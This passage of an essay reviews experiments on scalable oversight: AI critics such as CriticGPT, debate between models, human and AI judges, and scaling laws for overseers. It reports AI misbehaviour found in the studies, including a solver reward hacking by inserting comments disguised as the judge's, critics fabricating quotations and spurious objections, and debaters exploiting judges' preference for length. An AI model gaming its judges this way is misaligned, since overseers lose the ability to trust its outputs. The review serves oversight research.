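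Neither set is a fair sample of the bugs that reviewers overlook. Contractors invented the inserted bugs, which were more severe than the natural ones and unlike a model's usual mistakes. The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier reviewer had marked down for a clear problem, so the set contained no bug that every reviewer had missed. When comparing critiques, the raters also had a description of the known bug, which the critic lacked, so they knew what a good critique should mention.

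In a test closer to real discovery, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated as flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the critic had picked out the answers in the first group and its critique may have swayed the contractor. The 24% figure also means that about three in four of the critic's reports didn't concern a serious flaw.

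CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT did when prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique that made more claims was more likely to catch a particular bug, but also more likely to include a false or petty claim. They could adjust this tradeoff by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and giving candidates a larger or smaller bonus for each comment. They didn't know which balance was best for the people using the critiques.

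Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced reviews about as thorough as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs. They worked mostly as a filter, deleting the model's comments more often than they added their own. They could filter the comments because they could run the code. In the vault, the owner could use the reporter to reject invented dangers in the same way, but the reporter would also confirm any trivial complaint that was true.

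Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests, probably because raters agree less about critiques when there is no known bug to look for. Developers could train a vault critic on plans with planted harms, but they could only plant harms that somebody had already thought of. McAleese and colleagues caution that their code samples were short, and that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to explain.

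### Judges who can ask questions

A person with an AI critic still has to check one answer alone, whereas a debate gives the judge two sides to compare. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that both models had read. Over three rounds, one argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. The judge couldn't read the story but knew both answers from the start. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge questions it.

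| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also tested whether letting human judges ask questions helped. In one version of debate, the judge read a finished transcript. In the other, the judge could ask for clarification or question either debater after each round. Accuracy was the same in both versions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also found no significant effect in a preliminary test with AI judges.

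The errors suggest an explanation. In consultancy, judges most often reached a wrong verdict because they failed to draw out the key quotations from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. The vault's owner makes the same mistake by not asking the reporter about air. In debate, the opposing debater had a reason to produce those quotations, so the judge's questions mattered less. The most common cause of error in debate was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Because the debaters chose the evidence, their skill limited the judge's accuracy. But the judges already knew both possible answers, so the result is only weak evidence about whether questions help when nobody has mentioned the danger.

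Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating many arguments and keeping the one that another model expected the judge to like most. Verdicts became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants, so persuasion apparently did less harm when an opponent could answer it.

A tool in this experiment also did a small part of the truthful reporter's job. When a debater quoted the story, the tool checked whether the words appeared there and labelled the quotation as verified or unverified. It couldn't interpret a passage or detect what the debater had left out. Even so, Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, since a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise make up a story in which it was right. They also note that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was having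 read the story, and that debate may have looked better because the models tended to be more honest than a deceptive system would be.

### When the debaters are much stronger

Khan and colleagues' debaters had extra information, but future debaters may also be much more capable than their judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. It scores players in Elo points, the scale used in chess. In this model, a player's score in an oversight game rises steadily with general ability, except that it is flat for players too weak to play properly and for those who have mastered the game.

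They fitted this model to four games and calculated how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, people use a trusted model to oversee a stronger one, then trust that one to oversee the next. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger systems. In an ordinary head-to-head contest, a 400-point gap gives the weaker player about a 1 in 11 chance of winning.

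Debate did best by a wide margin, though an overseer who succeeds about half the time gives little protection. In Mafia, players have to work out who is secretly working against them, and Backdoor Code presumably hides its flaw too, whereas in a debate the judge sees the disagreement. The results would fit the idea that hidden problems are harder to oversee than stated ones, but they are weak evidence for it because the four games differ in many other ways.

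### Arguing for a position the model shares

The hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie assumes that the debater on the wrong side knows that side is wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate a model's beliefs from the truth by using questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They counted a position as a model's belief if the model gave it repeatedly and kept to it when they reworded the question. Of 300 questions, 145 passed this test for all four models.

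Before the debate, each model read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own belief, then chose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the described judge would favor. The actual judge was a weaker language model that was told to be objective and did not play the described character. Models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they believed. But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

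Carro and colleagues see the persuasion result as support for debate, but it may instead reflect similar opinions that the models and the judge already had. A position that most models hold would then do well whoever argued for it. The researchers had each model argue both sides, but this doesn't remove the effect of an opinion that the debaters and the judge share.

The choice of sides is more worrying for the vault. A critic that picks whatever the judge is likely to agree with would point out the dangers the owner already fears and have less reason to mention the air. But this experiment tested only the choice between two stated positions, and there was no right answer to check the verdicts against.

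Speaking order also affected the judge, who favoured the second debater when the two took turns and the second could see what the first had just said. Critics and defenders of a plan have to answer each other too, so an overseer would need to check that the last speaker isn't winning merely by speaking last.

### Critics that know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge one proposed answer instead of two. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, acting as judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could agree, it had no incentive to raise false alarms, unlike a critic rewarded for rejection.

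The researchers compared these debates with open consultancy, in which the first model defended its own solution and no critic replied. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

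| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judges who checked, without a critic | Judges who checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
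| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Simpler instructions for the judge halved the gain for the first pair, to 7.3 points.

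In the three successful pairs, the critic mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions they rejected barely changed. The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rounds of argument at least 94% of the time. On the programming problems, a second consultant arguing for a solution didn't help as much as a critic, so the gain didn't come only from giving judges more text.

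Here the judge didn't know where the error was, and a good critic could find it. But everyone knew what would count as an error, because the code had to pass its tests and the puzzle had one correct grid. In the vault, a similar critic would find an overlooked way to steal the diamond. The owner would have asked about theft anyway, and still no one would ask about the air.

### Training a critic to win

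Elasky and colleagues used the models without further training, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to win debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model learns from the scores that another gives it. The learner often finds ways to earn high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

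The Google DeepMind team trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. The judge was a fixed, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the simple version, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

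Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learnt to insert comments made to look as if the judge had written them, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed close to the truth for much longer, and the solver kept its peak accuracy. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that learnt from the true answers. The gain at the peak is modest, but the stable accuracy matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

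The critic's behaviour is less reassuring. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped and also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against them, but both groups learnt the same combative style because the reward outweighed the instructions. So a developer couldn't make a vault critic fair just by telling it to be.

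Word limits turned out to be essential. In early runs without them, the critic's replies kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for lengthy text. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length, but also left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers say that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier problems with a weaker model. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learnt to fool the judge with spurious objections.

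The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic began making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that later rounds add nothing, but their critics weren't learning to mislead. A reply is probably more useful when the critic makes false claims.

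A truthful reporter would have caught those invented quotations, but it might not have helped with another difficulty, which appeared when the researchers trained the critic on the true answers. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learnt to do it well, but one that had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. As with the summaries, the model could tell good answers from bad ones better than it could make the difference clear to someone else, though the slow improvement may have been due as much to the judge being hard to persuade as to the critic.

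In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. Debates in which the critic stayed fixed while the solver learnt did no better either, so the critic apparently has to improve alongside the solver. In a separate test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction. They call this a fairly mild test, since a model with misaligned goals of its own might behave differently.

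All of these experiments concerned mathematics, where the judge knew the dispute was over whether the final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect on subjects with no such answer.

### People and AI models as judges

Trained debaters will probably face both human and AI judges, who may respond differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using experiments with 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, and the researchers chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge picked one of two statements about a narrower point, read a debate between two copies of Claude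 Opus 4.5, and picked again.

Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The improvement from debate is less impressive than it sounds. The debate group's percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. Chance could also explain the difference between the two groups' final scores.

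Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88%, much higher than this. Their debaters could show verified quotations from a text that settled the question, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters could offer only arguments. Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed, but it fits the view that debate works best when the judge can rely on some of the evidence.

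One part of the study tested whether a debate teaches people anything beyond its own topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, for example, a judge might answer a question about an accident in 2000 instead. Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions before the debate and 58.4% on the new ones afterwards. The difference wasn't significant, so the researchers' suggestion that the benefit carries over needs more data. Knowing whether it does would be useful, because an owner who learns about one danger in a debate might start to think of related ones.

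AI judges gave mixed results. These figures are for judges with no instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

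The paper's title is a slightly stronger claim than this. Most of the AI judges started out right in more than 80% of cases, which left little for a debate to correct, while the human judges started below chance. The large fall for Gemma, a small model, is still a reason for caution about using weak models as cheap judges.

The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs, to make them more like the human judges. Debate then significantly improved two of the five larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse when it had a false belief, with its accuracy falling from 13.1% to 8.1%. This may not be a failure of persuasion, because a model may treat a belief in its instructions as a role it should keep playing.

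Using several human judges helped if they voted separately. Weighting their votes by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion after the debate gave no further improvement. Discussion among copies of a single AI model made their judgments worse when they had to reach a consensus. When one judge in a group of three disagreed with the other two, that judge gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models. An overseer who appoints a committee of identical judges could therefore lose the vote of the one member who understood the critic's point.

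### A harm outside the judge's list

These experiments differ in what the judge starts with and in how anyone could check the facts.

| Experiment | What the judge has at the start | What the helpers can add | How the judge can check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | One summary, and instructions to find flaws | Flaws that the reader missed | Read the passage |
| McAleese and colleagues | One piece of code | Bugs that the reviewer missed | Run the code |
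| Khan and colleagues | Two answers | Arguments and quotations | Rely on verified quotations |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Two positions on a contested question | Arguments | No right answer exists |
| Elasky and colleagues | One answer and a fixed standard of correctness | An error in the answer | Work through the problem |
| Kenton and colleagues | One answer and a fixed standard of correctness | An error in the solution | Work through the problem |
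| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Two statements | Arguments | Weigh the arguments |

None of these experiments includes a planted harm outside the standard the judge is already applying, and none gives debaters a system that truthfully answers whatever they ask. The hidden flaws in the summaries are the closest to an unasked question, and Khan and colleagues' verified quotations are the closest to a truthful reporter, but none of the experiments combined the two.

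Such an experiment wouldn't be especially hard to run. Researchers could write a set of plans, plant one kind of harm in half of them, and record the consequences of each plan in a database that always answers correctly. They would give the judges a checklist that leaves out that harm. Judges could then work alone, with an assistant, with a critic, or with a critic and a defender, and the researchers would count both the harmful plans approved and the safe plans rejected. If a helper raised detection from 27% to 45%, as the model did on the summaries, about 110 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
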